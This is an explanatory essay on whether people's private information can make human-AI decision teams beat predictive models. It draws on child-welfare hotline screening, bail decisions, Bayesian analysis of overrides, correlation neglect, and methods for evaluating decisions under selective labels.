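# Private human information as a source of human-AI complementarity

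## What people know that a model does not

Courts, employers, hospitals and public agencies use predictive models to estimate the chance that, for example, a defendant will miss his court date, a new hire will quit or a patient is having a heart attack. A person usually makes the final decision and often knows facts about the case that nobody gave the model. Economists call such facts private information. Researchers in economics, medicine and computer science study whether these facts can make a person and a model together more accurate than the model alone.

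Suppose a preschool teacher calls the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A four-year-old has come in with a two-day-old burn across his palm and no dressing on it. He says he pulled a pan off the stove while nobody else was home. The teacher does not claim that anyone hurt him on purpose. Pennsylvania requires an investigation of every report of physical or sexual abuse, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), but the county can decide whether to screen in a report of poor supervision, which means sending it for investigation, or screen it out, which means closing it without one.

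Since August 2016, the screeners who take these calls have also had a risk score, according to Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. A statistical model uses data from the county's data warehouse to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 20, the likelihood that the child will come to harm within two years. The model's inputs include demographics, earlier contact with child welfare, criminal justice records and behavioral health records for the people connected to the report, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) reports that the screening unit checks the caller's account against official data, adds other relevant household members, looks up the names in the data warehouse, and then generates the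 score. The calculation therefore includes the history of everyone in the boy's home but not the empty house or the two-day-old burn.

That is slightly oversimplified, because in 2018 the county added a variable for the type of allegation. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) describe this change in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, for which they spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the county's office. A screener can now enter "Neglect" or "No/Inadequate Home", which may change the score, but she has no field for what the boy said about the pan.

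### Notation and terms

X is the observable information, meaning the recorded facts that the model uses as inputs. The screener can usually see these too. V is her private information, the facts she has and the model does not. Y is the outcome the model predicts, here placement in foster care within two years, with Y = 1 if it happens. The model's score, a(X), depends only on X. D is the screener's decision to screen in or out.

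A good model gets a(X) close to P(Y = 1 | X), the share of cases with these records in which the outcome occurs. A screener who correctly used both the records and her private information V would arrive at P(Y = 1 | X, V). Her private information can improve prediction only where those two probabilities differ. Suppose 1,000 reports have the same score and 100 of them end in placement, so 10% is the right estimate for the group. In 100 of the 1,000 calls, the caller describes an untreated injury, and 30 of those cases end in placement. Of the other 900, 70 do, or just under 8%. A screener who heard the calls can tell the 30% cases from the 8% cases, but the model gives them all the same score. If only 10 of the 100 injury calls had ended in placement, the same 10% rate as the whole group, hearing about the injury would not have helped her predict placement, however vivid or upsetting it was.

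*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) uses the related concept of "unobservables", which are features that influence the outcome Y but are unavailable to the model, whether or not a person knows them. Private information only partly overlaps with unobservables, because the screener never learns some of what influences the outcome and also learns things that have no bearing on it.

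An override is a decision that departs from what the score implies. If the rule is to investigate at or above a threshold t, screening out a report with a(X) ≥ t is an override, and so is screening in a report with a(X) < t. Discretion is the right to override, which agencies grant to varying degrees. In the Allegheny County system, as De-Arteaga and colleagues describe it, a report with a placement score of 18 or more gets a "mandatory screen-in" label, and closing the report requires a supervisor's approval.

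Complementarity means that a human and a model together perform better than either does alone. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) defines it this way and allows any measure of performance, not only accuracy. A team that does better than the unaided human but worse than the unaided model does not meet this definition.

The two remaining terms describe what can go wrong on the human side. Noise is variation in decisions that has nothing to do with the outcome, as when two screeners would decide the same call differently. Bias is a systematic error, such as giving too much weight to one feature or judging one group too harshly, and models can have it as well as people. It helps to write the screener's own estimate of the risk, h, as a sum:

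h = P(Y = 1 | X, V) + b + e

Here b is bias and e is noise. Private information enters only through the first term. Whether a team gains from it depends on how large its contribution is relative to b and e, and on how the person combines her estimate with the model's score.

### Why the model lacks the fact

A model can lack a fact because nobody wrote it down, because it sits in text or images that the model does not read, because it comes up too seldom to learn from, or because it is too new. A judge, a hiring manager, a call screener and a physician might each have facts of every kind:

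| Why the model lacks it | Bail | Hiring | Child welfare | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | The defendant's sister is in the courtroom and nods when he promises to return | The applicant asks sharp questions on a tour of the shop floor | The caller hesitates when the screener asks who was home | The patient looks gray and is sweating |
| It is in text or images the model does not read | The officer's written account of the arrest | A former manager's reference letter | The written narrative of the call | A chest X-ray, where the model uses only lab values |
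| It is too rare to learn from | He missed court because a flood cut off his street | She left her last three jobs because each firm burned down | A clerk merged the files of two families | The patient's heart is on the right side, which changes the usual heart tracing |
| It is too recent | He started a job on Monday | She passed a licensing exam after she applied | A relative came to stay last week | The pain began after the last blood test |

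Most people who defend human judgment have unrecorded facts in mind. Rastogi and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who sees how a patient presents physically and a judge who learns something about a defendant's disposition in person. At the Allegheny hotline, Kawakami and colleagues watched screeners consider who the caller was, how they were related to the family, and what motive they might have. These facts are also the hardest to check later, since there is no record of them. Adding a box to the form would not easily fix this because, as Holstein and colleagues point out, such perceptions are often difficult to put into words without losing the context that made them useful.

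Other facts are recorded, but in text that the model does not read. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of a risk score with child-protection teams in Colorado. A hotline worker writes down the allegation, and a team of about five reviews it with the family's history. The score used past child welfare records, not the written allegation. For the 30% of families with no such records, the model had little information, and most of what anyone knew was in the allegation.

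A form can lose information that the same person records in case notes. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena and Sage, 2022) compared the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a structured questionnaire that more than 30 US states have adopted, with the case notes of the caseworkers who used it. The scores did not match the family risk described in the notes. This mismatch does not show that the notes were more accurate, since caseworkers can make mistakes in notes as easily as on forms.

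A model may also lack recorded data other than text. Holstein and colleagues mention a model that uses EEG signals, which record the brain's electrical activity, to predict neurological recovery in comatose patients after cardiac arrest. The physician may also have a series of recorded test results that the model does not use. This information can stop being private as soon as someone gives the model the data, and text can stop being private once someone builds a model that reads it. To analyze their teams' discussion notes, Grimon and Mills used a sentence transformer, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers that a statistical model can use as an input.

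The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a fact too rare for a model to learn from. In the 1950s, while comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, he imagined a formula that gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. If we then learn that the professor has just broken his leg, we should abandon that estimate. The formula has no term for broken legs because the people in its data hardly ever had one, so even careful fitting could not have produced a weight for it. A person can correct the prediction without data on broken legs and movie attendance because she knows how a broken leg affects someone's plans for the evening.

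Meehl's broken-leg example accepts the formula's probability of 0.9 and adds a fact. It does not rely on the broader objection that statistics cannot be applied to individuals. Gordon Allport, a psychologist whom Meehl quotes, raised that objection when he argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl's example is persuasive because a broken leg is so decisive, and few facts in a courtroom or a clinic come close. A defendant's heartfelt apology can seem just as decisive to a judge and still not help her predict whether he will reoffend.

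Recent facts are ordinary facts that have not yet reached the database. Kawakami and colleagues describe a report that workers screened in despite its low score because the caller had raised concerns about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no input for the visit. Updating the database faster would reduce the number of such facts, though a houseguest may never appear in any county record.

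Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. Another report in the same study had a high score that seemed to come mainly from the father's records. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the workers overrode the score. His jail term is presumably in a public file, but the lack of contact probably isn't.

People are also unsure which information the model uses (X) and which only they have (V). One Allegheny screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then added "Caregiver Substance Abuse" and "Neglect", reran the score, and saw it rise. A screener who wrongly believes the model doesn't use a fact is liable to count that fact twice.

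### Better use of the same data, and different aims

A person can beat a model without any private information, by making better use of the model's inputs. A screener in the Allegheny study judged a parent's old criminal offenses irrelevant because a clean decade had followed them and there were other signs that the parent had "started a new life". She used private information if those other signs came from the phone call, but not if they were all in the file.

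A better model trained on the same records could remove her advantage by learning that old offenses followed by a clean decade mean little. Such an improvement in processing closes the gap between a(X) and P(Y = 1 | X). Private information accounts for the gap between P(Y = 1 | X) and P(Y = 1 | X, V), which no function of X can close. Rastogi and colleagues make the same distinction in their taxonomy, listing access to different information under inputs and differences in reasoning under internal processing. Meehl's example involves both, since the fact about the leg is private and a person needs some understanding of cause and effect to use it.

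People may also override a model because they have a different aim. The Allegheny score estimates risk over two years, while many of the screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed saw their job as keeping children safe in the near term. One supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers who would have had to follow it up. She may have fully agreed with the model's estimate of the risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that adherence to such a tool is different from trust in it, because the risk it estimates is one factor among several, including resources and recent investigations.

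Omitted objectives are aims that the model's target leaves out. They can be legitimate or not. A lender may want to keep a long-standing client (an example from Rastogi and colleagues), and a manager may want to hire his nephew. Grimon and Mills suggest that their workers considered how much an investigation would help a child, while the model predicted how much risk the child faced. A high-risk family that already has a caseworker visiting every week may gain little from another investigation, so a worker may decide not to open one. Anyone who scored that decision against Y alone could easily mistake it for a forecasting error.

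### What an override can carry

A screener might recommend closing a report with a score of 19, and a supervisor might approve. The family's many earlier reports raised the score, but the screener believes that two separated parents are reporting each other during a dispute. Allegheny workers call these "retaliation reports", and Kawakami and colleagues saw a few screeners handle reports they believed were retaliatory.

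The screener's override may reflect knowledge, bias or noise. It reflects knowledge if, given what she heard on the phone, the risk is lower than the records suggest. It reflects bias if she tends to discount anything an estranged parent reports, including the reports that are true. It is noise if the call came at the end of a long shift and the colleague at the next desk would have sent it on. In every case the county's file contains the same two entries, a score of 19 and a decision to screen out. Her written reason does not settle the matter, because a screener can give a fluent and sincere account of a custody fight in all three cases.

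Kawakami and colleagues documented what hotline workers knew and how they used it, but did not follow the children afterwards. Their cases are good evidence that the workers had private information, but they don't show how often it improved a decision. Distinguishing knowledge from bias and noise requires outcomes for many such decisions, and outcomes are often missing when workers override the model. When a county closes a report without an investigation, nobody learns what an investigation would have found. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because the outcome is visible only for the cases that a human decided one way.

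## When private information lets a team beat the algorithm

For a screener and a risk score together to predict better than the score alone, four things have to be true:

1. Her private information V predicts the outcome Y among cases with the same observable information X.
2. She perceives V when it is there.
3. She gives V the right weight beside the score.
4. Her other departures from the score, which come from bias or noise, cost less than V gains.

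A team can do worse than the model even when the person's private information V predicts the outcome Y. Arguments for human judgment often show only that V predicts Y, with a story about a case in which someone knew a decisive fact. But a physician may fail to notice that her patient looks gray, or notice it and dismiss it, or treat him correctly and then order needless tests for the next six patients. Complementarity also requires the team to beat the person working alone, which follows if the team beats the model and the model beats the person.

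### A worked example

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 people a 20% risk of some outcome. Suppose also that a needless action is as bad as a missed case, so acting is right for anyone whose risk is above 50%. The human sees a cue that the model lacks. The 100 people with the cue have a 65% risk, and the other 900 have a 15% risk. The model's 20% is correct for the whole group, since 65 + 135 = 200 of the 1,000 will have the outcome.

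| Group | People | Will have the outcome | Errors if she leaves them all alone | Errors if she acts on them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 100 | 65 | 65 | 35 |
| Cue absent | 900 | 135 | 135 | 765 |

If she follows the model alone, she acts on nobody and makes 200 errors. If she acts only on the 100 people with the cue, she makes 35 + 135 = 170 errors, so her private information prevents 30 errors.

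Suppose she also acts on some of the 900 people without the cue for no good reason. Leaving one of them alone is a mistake 15% of the time and acting is a mistake 85% of the time, so each groundless override adds 0.7 expected errors. About 43 such overrides, or one for every 21 of these people, would erase the whole gain of 30, and a tired person could plausibly make that many.

Each well-founded override prevents only 0.3 errors on average (0.65 − 0.35), less than half the number a groundless one adds. More than seven in ten of her overrides must therefore be based on the cue for the team to make fewer errors than the algorithm alone. At exactly seven in ten, the average risk among the people whose predictions she overrides is 50%, and her overrides leave the expected number of errors unchanged.

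The other premises can fail in the same example. If she notices the cue in only half of the people who have it, she avoids 15 errors, and about 21 groundless overrides would cancel that gain. If she notices it every time but gives it too little weight, she may avoid none. The cue is 7.4 times as common among people who will have the outcome (65 of 200) as among those who won't (35 of 800). The model's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and by Bayes's rule she should multiply those odds by 7.4, which gives a probability of 65%. A cautious screener who moves only to 45% has understood the cue and its direction but stays below the threshold, so she makes the same 200 errors as the model.

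A cue can also predict the outcome without improving the decision. If the cue had identified 100 people with a 45% risk, knowing this would have made her estimates more accurate without changing any of her actions.

### Why a perfect Bayesian cannot lose

Someone who used both the score and the cue perfectly would make 170 errors and no groundless overrides. In general, having both signals never makes a perfect Bayesian, someone who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, do worse in expectation. She can always ignore V and use any rule based on X alone, so her best rule with both signals is at least as good as her best rule with X alone.

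The guarantee holds on average, not in every case. In the example, she still acts needlessly on 35 people whom the model would have left alone. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that she would also have to know how reliable the AI is, how reliable she is, and when the two tend to agree or to err. Hardly anyone who answers a hotline or works in an emergency room knows this, and the paper is mostly about what happens when they don't.

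### The value of a signal and the cost of misusing it

Amin and colleagues define the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could achieve by using it. Write H for everything the human knows, A for the AI's output and v for value. The marginal value of the AI to the human is what it adds to her own knowledge:

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

Conversely, v(H | A) = v(A, H) − v(A) is what her knowledge adds to the model's, so it measures the potential gain from private information. We can calculate it for the worked example by scoring forecasts by squared error. Forecasting 20% for everyone has an expected squared error of 0.16. Forecasting 65% for people with the cue and 15% for the others lowers it to 0.1375, so the cue's marginal value is 0.0225.

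Real people don't collect all of this value. For squared error and a family of similar losses, Amin and colleagues prove that the gain from giving a person an AI's output is exactly

gain over the human alone = v(A | H) − misuse penalty

where the penalty is the expected distance between what she decides and what a perfect Bayesian with the same information would decide. The same algebra gives the team's gain over the AI alone as v(H | A) minus the same penalty. The premise that V predicts Y concerns the value term, and bias, noise and wrong weights all enter through the penalty.

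A signal's value in combination with another can be very different from its value alone. Amin and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm in 1% of healthy patients. Based on a flag from either one alone, the probability of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the same patient and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 83.1%.

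Averaging the two opinions would miss this, since the average of 6.5% and 6.5% is 6.5%. Some research on human-AI teams still considers only averages. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a person and a model that shared some of ten features and each saw others alone. They combined the two predictions with a weighted average, which always lies between them. With the best weights, the combination had a lower error than either party alone. Blending the predictions in each case worked well when the two shared few features, but as they shared more, it became better to pick one party's prediction case by case. These results show the best that averaging could do in this simulation, because the researchers chose the weights using the test cases.

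### Overlap and double counting

The jump to 83.1% depends on the physician and the AI making independent errors. If both flagged the patient because of the same smudge on the same X-ray, the second flag would add nothing, and the probability would still be 6.5%. A physician who treated the flags as independent would be badly overconfident. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

A screener can make the same mistake with facts the score already includes. Suppose an allegation type raises the true risk from 20% to 40%, and the model already uses it, so the score is 40%. A screener who thinks the model ignores allegations, as one in Allegheny County did, will adjust for the allegation again and raise her estimate to 64%. If the threshold for action is 50%, she will act on every such case. In 100 of these cases, she will make 60 errors, compared with 40 if she had followed the score.

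Amin and colleagues model this by imagining a large pool of small clues about the outcome. The human sees some of the clues, the AI sees some, and each forms an average. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. At λ = 0, everything behind the AI's output is new to her, and at λ = 1 she knew all of it. The strength of each signal is its precision, τ, which rises with the number of clues behind it. The person in the model knows how precise both signals are but believes that they are independent. Her expected squared error is

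1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

where T is the sum of three precisions: the AI's (τ_A), her own, and that of the background knowledge that everyone starts with. The first term is the error she would have if the signals really were independent, and the second is what the overlap costs her.

The table applies their formulas with the overlap set to 0.67 and both her precision and the background knowledge's precision set to 1. Lower numbers are better.

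| Who decides | Weak AI (τ_A = 0.3) | AI as precise as the human (τ_A = 1) | Stronger AI (τ_A = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.769 | 0.500 | 0.435 |
| Human with AI, double counting | 0.511 | 0.482 | 0.463 |
| Human with AI, perfect Bayesian | 0.491 | 0.455 | 0.427 |

The perfect Bayesian beats both the human alone and the AI alone in every column, but the person who double counts beats both only in the middle one. With a weak AI, she makes worse decisions than she would alone, because the AI's advice mostly repeats what she knows and she takes the repetition for confirmation. With a strong AI, she makes better decisions than she would alone, but worse ones than the AI would make without her. At this overlap, she and the AI achieve complementarity only when the AI's precision is between 0.68 and about 1.10.

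The range of AI strengths at which the pair beats both the human alone and the AI alone narrows as overlap rises. With the same precisions for the human and the background knowledge, it shrinks to nothing at an overlap of 0.75, and above that either the human or the AI alone is always best. When overlap is below one half, adding an AI of any strength improves on the human alone, although a strong enough AI does better still by itself. At zero overlap, however, the human's belief that the signals are independent is correct, so the penalty disappears and the pair beats the AI alone at any strength.

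Even someone who neglects correlation can therefore use purely private information safely. But people with private information usually see the records as well. When a screener has only taken the call, little of what she knows is already reflected in the score. Spending ten minutes reading the family's file greatly increases that overlap without giving her any more private facts.

Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, as long as the AI uses the same kind of data. If it picks up more clues at random from one pool, the share that people already know stays about the same. Overlap changes when the pool changes, as it would if a county gave its model the written narratives of calls, which the screeners already know. As a remedy, they suggest training AI to predict what people miss.

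These results come from a simplified model of a person, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work. The modeled person averages her own clues perfectly, so the AI can help her only by supplying clues she lacks. In practice, an AI's score may help because it weighs the shared records better than she does, in which case high overlap would do less harm than in the model.

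In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Bennouna (2026) shows that giving the AI too little weight out of distrust can offset double counting, so persuading people to trust it more may lower their accuracy. He applied his model to ChatBench, a data set of people answering questions with a chatbot's help. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, though people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that a perfect Bayesian would. He estimates that GPT-4o, released in 2024, would already have done better without the human.

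### Shared errors and unknown quality

A person and a model that rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that when their errors are correlated above a certain limit, no rule that combines their answers according to how confident each is can beat the better of the two. The limit falls as the number of possible answers grows, and with 16 it is about a quarter of what it is with two. The theorem doesn't cover discussion that produces a new answer. Discussion matters for private information because a physician who says the patient looks gray tells the team more than one who says only that she is 80% sure.

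*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026), presented in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, drops the assumption that the decision-maker knows how good the AI is. She knows how accurate her own forecasts are, and she can see how often the AI agrees with her because its predictions are easy to get. But she doesn't know how closely those predictions track the truth, because the truth is much harder to find out. A scientist, for instance, can ask a language model to predict the results of a thousand experiments but can run only a few of them.

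If she knew the AI's quality, she could benefit from any information in its output that she didn't already have. Because she doesn't, Byun and Wilder look for a robust strategy, one that helps her, or at least does no harm, at every level of quality she considers possible. They show that such a strategy exists if she can assume that the AI's predictions have at least some minimum covariance, δ, with the truth and that its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers. She takes the part of the AI's prediction that she could not have guessed from her own and moves her forecast a small, conservative amount in that direction.

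If the errors may be positively correlated, a robust gain is possible only when

γ < δ × (share of the variance in her forecasts that is error)

where γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that she considers possible. Suppose δ is 0.4. If half of the variance in her forecasts is error, γ can be anything up to 0.2. If she is an expert and only a tenth of it is error, the limit drops to 0.04. The better she is, the less shared error she can tolerate. Byun and Wilder read this as a shift from complementarity toward automation, since the AI then helps mainly by making up for her weakness.

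For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund a project, their strategy is to overrule the expert's rejection only if a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the chance of success still favors funding, and to overrule her approval only if a deliberately optimistic estimate still favors rejection.

Byun and Wilder compare the human-AI pair only with the human alone, but complementarity also requires the pair to beat the machine alone. Their algebra for forecasts doesn't depend on which signal comes from the machine, however, so the roles can be reversed. An agency may have years of data on its score's accuracy and none on its screeners' judgment. In that case, the same condition means that the agency can safely let a screener's judgment shift the score's estimate if her errors are unrelated to the score's. It also means that a more accurate score leaves less room for errors they share. A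 fact from a phone call is more likely to meet the condition than a second reading of the family's file. How much freedom to give the screener is a harder question that also depends on her aims.

Byun and Wilder also measured the correlation between the errors of people and those of two 2025 language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. They used 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, a 2025 forecasting benchmark, and forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments run between 2016 and 2022. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 on the survey experiments. The researchers then tried prompts meant to make the AI think differently from people. Only the prompt asking for contrarian reasoning produced a negative correlation, −0.34 on the survey experiments. The robust strategy then lowered the mean squared error from 0.00524, the best achievable with the human forecasts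 alone, to 0.00490. On ForecastBench, the best prompt lowered the error from 0.154 to 0.153.

This is good evidence that a language model and a person working from public information make similar mistakes. It is weaker evidence about private information, because someone forecasting a public question seldom has information comparable to what a conversation with the defendant provides.

### Context against more data

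Defenders of human judgment also point to the number of facts that might matter. A model has a fixed list of inputs, while a person can ask about whatever seems relevant in a given case. Iakovlev and Liang (2024) open *The Value of Context* with the surgeon Atul Gawande's version of Meehl's broken-leg example. Gawande adds that no formula can account for the endless range of such events. Iakovlev and Liang then ask how much the flexibility to choose what to ask about is worth.

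In Iakovlev and Liang's model, a patient has some standard characteristics, such as symptoms and lab results, and many nonstandard ones, such as religious practices or data from a fitness tracker. An algorithm receives a large share of the nonstandard characteristics, but the same ones for every patient. A human evaluator learns a smaller share, but conversation can bring out different ones for each patient. Iakovlev and Liang assume the best case for the human, in which she learns whichever facts would help that patient most. They define the value of context as the improvement over an evaluation based only on the standard characteristics.

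The value of context can be large. A patient who mentions that he is fasting may completely change what his dizziness and electrolyte levels mean. But Iakovlev and Liang prove that if nobody knows in advance which nonstandard facts matter or in which direction, the expected value of context shrinks toward zero as the number of such facts grows, even for the patient whom context would help most.

If there are 20 nonstandard yes-or-no facts and the evaluator can learn two, the other 18 can still combine in 262,144 ways. Her estimate is an average over all of those combinations, so it barely changes. Adding more facts also gives her more pairs to choose from (20 facts make 190 pairs), and a lucky choice could matter a lot. But the number of combinations she averages over grows faster than the number of pairs, so the averaging outweighs the benefit of having more choices.

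A patient who wants an accurate diagnosis should then prefer the algorithm. Under mild conditions, this holds with as few as 14 characteristics if the human sees 10% of them and the algorithm sees 90%. Someone who dislikes risk and whose payoff depends on the evaluation itself, such as a worker paid according to his rating, prefers the human instead, because an evaluator with less information gives less extreme ratings.

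The theorem fails when people know what a fact means. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient being checked for thyroid disease who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster. Meehl's broken-leg example is an exception for the same reason. The theorem also fails when so few facts matter that a person can learn them all, as when a job candidate's ability depends on ten things that one interview can cover.

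The result is less encouraging about the small impressions people form in interviews and phone calls. A caller's hesitation might mean that she is lying, frightened or driving. If the screener doesn't know whether the hesitation should raise or lower her prediction, then under the theorem she has little reason to expect it to help much, and the same is true of a hundred similar impressions. But complete ignorance is a strong assumption, and an experienced screener may have learned what some hesitations mean.

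Iakovlev and Liang's main model compares a human with an algorithm and does not include a team of the two. They assume that both update their beliefs without error, and they leave out information that the algorithm cannot access at all. But they also offer a second interpretation, in which the algorithm uses the standard characteristics as inputs and a human manager suggests more. The value of context then measures how much more accurate the algorithm would become if its developers retrained it with the added characteristics. Under the same assumption of ignorance about what those characteristics mean, the expected improvement is again small. They also note that large language models can converse, so a patient may be able to tell a machine that he is fasting.

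## How to test whether overrides contain private information

It is hard to tell whether people who override a model are using private information, because their decisions leave many outcomes unobserved, a problem called selective labels. If a judge detains a defendant until trial, nobody finds out whether he would have come to court, and an employer never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. As D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for evaluating a new system come from the same human decisions that the system might improve.

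Physicians create a similar gap when they order a definitive test for only some patients. Medical researchers call the resulting error "verification bias" and have studied it since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).

### Why outcomes among the released mislead

Suppose a judge handles 1,000 bail cases and releases 800 defendants. A risk score ranks the same 1,000 people. If release depended only on the score, the 800 people with the lowest scores would go free. Misconduct here means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends.

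| | Judge released | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|
| Low score (ranking would release) | 700 defendants, 70 with misconduct | 100 defendants, outcome unknown |
| High score (ranking would detain) | 100 defendants, 20 with misconduct | 100 defendants, outcome unknown |

Of the 800 defendants the judge released, 90 committed misconduct, or 11.25%. To find the rate if the judge had followed the ranking, we would need outcomes for all 800 low-score defendants, but the judge jailed 100 of them. A researcher who looks only at the low-score defendants who were released gets 70 out of 700, or 10%, and concludes that the judge did worse than the score.

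But perhaps the judge detained those 100 people because of something she knew, and 40 of them would have committed misconduct if released. The ranking's true rate would then be 110 out of 800, or 13.75%, which is 2.5 percentage points worse than the judge's. The researcher got the wrong answer because the judge's detentions had removed the riskiest low-score defendants from his data. The better she is at spotting such people, the better the score looks among those she releases.

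Without information about the missing 100, the ranking's rate could be anything from 8.75% to 21.25%. The usual statistical remedy fills the gap with the outcomes of released defendants who have the same records. This assumes that released and detained defendants with the same records are equally risky, which rules out the private information the researcher is trying to find. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden differences leads to misleading evaluations. Many of these remedies also require every kind of defendant to have some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely reasonable, since the outcomes of defendants whom every judge would detain are never known. When judges see more than the records, researchers need further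 assumptions to get a single answer rather than a range, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows for certain measures of error.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, recover the missing outcomes by using differences between judges. For each judge they estimate

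ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

where M(judge) is the misconduct rate among the defendants she released. M(algorithm) is the algorithmic counterfactual, the rate that would have followed if the score's ranking had chosen the same number of people to release. A negative ΔM means that her discretion made decisions more accurate.

The comparison holds the release rate fixed because judges differ in how many people they are willing to detain. A strict judge may constantly override the algorithm's recommendations while agreeing with its ranking of who is riskier, in which case her ΔM is zero. At equal release rates, every person a judge frees against the ranking is offset by one she detains against it, so ΔM depends only on which of those two groups is riskier. In the example, the people the judge freed against the ranking had a 20% misconduct rate, and those she detained against it would have had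 a 40% rate.

Nobody can observe the 40% directly, so Angelova and colleagues estimate it using the way the court assigned cases. About 60 judges covered its shifts in rotation, so among people arrested at the same time and place, the choice of judge was close to random, and each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released nearly everyone with a low score, the misconduct rate among those people would be a good estimate for all low-score defendants, including those other judges detained.

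If no judge is that lenient, Angelova and colleagues extrapolate. Suppose three judges release 85%, 90% and 95% of their low-score defendants, and the misconduct rates among those they release are 10%, 11.25% and 12.5%. A straight line through these points reaches 13.75% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated misconduct rate for the whole low-score group. They repeat this at a series of score cutoffs and join the results with straight lines to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every judge's release rate.

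The estimates for individual judges are noisy, so the researchers adjust for sampling error and report the share of judges who do better or worse than the algorithm. In their data from October 2016 to March 2020, an estimated 90% did worse. The precision of this estimate depends mostly on the random assignment. When the researchers ignored it and assumed either the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

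Angelova and colleagues' method assumes that the average relationship between release rates and misconduct rates continues up to a release rate of 100%. It does not require a lenient judge to release everyone whom a strict judge would release. Many studies of randomly assigned judges make that assumption, but it would effectively mean that all judges were equally good at predicting misconduct. If few judges are lenient, the line fitted to the data has to extend far beyond them, and the estimate depends more on the line's shape. For all defendants together, a straight line gave a misconduct rate of 14.7%, while a line fitted mainly to the most lenient judges gave 13.5%. As a check, the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and put bounds on the rest. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

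The effects of release conditions can also show up in ΔM as better prediction. For example, a judge may order drug treatment, and if it works, her misconduct rate falls because she changed what the defendant did.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed an earlier method, called contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It also uses judges who differ in leniency and see similar cases, but it avoids extrapolation. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 900 of her 1,000 defendants, so 900 outcomes are known. To see how the algorithm would do at a release rate of 80%, the researcher ranks those 900 people by the algorithm's risk score, removes the 100 riskiest, counts the misconduct among the remaining 800, and compares the result with that of judges who release 80%.

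Contraction cannot evaluate any release rate above the most lenient judge's own. It also leaves out the 100 people she detained, although the algorithm might have released some of them. If she detained them because of private information, leaving them out makes the algorithm look better than it is. This bias is smaller when she detains fewer people. The most lenient decision-maker is also the most useful for researchers who calculate bounds instead. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that her decisions give the tightest lower bound on the missing outcomes.

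### Comparing a judge with a model of herself

A judge with a negative ΔM may have private information, or she may beat the score by reading the same records more carefully, since many bail scores are simple point systems. To separate the two explanations, Angelova and colleagues build a second model that predicts the judge's decisions instead of the defendants' behavior.

They train this model on X alone to estimate the probability that the judge will release a given defendant. They then rank defendants by that probability, select as many for release as she did, starting with the most likely, and estimate the resulting misconduct rate with the same extrapolation as before. The model reproduces her habits, including her mistaken ones, as far as they depend on the records. Her departures from it come from private information or noise. If her misconduct rate is lower than the model's, at least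 some of her private information must be informative. If it is higher, her departures are doing more harm than good.

Suppose the judge in the table has a misconduct rate of 11.25%, the algorithm has 13.75%, and the model of the judge has 14.25%. She weighs the records slightly worse than the algorithm does, which raises her rate by half a percentage point, but her departures from her own habits lower it by three points. If a colleague had the same habits but an actual rate of 16%, his departures would have raised his rate by 1.75 points.

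Selective labels don't interfere with training a model of the judge, since every case has a decision even if it has no outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) illustrates this with simulations based on child-maltreatment hotlines. When the researchers hid the outcomes of cases that workers had screened out, every method got worse except the one trained only on human decisions. Missing outcomes still matter when researchers then estimate how well the model would have done.

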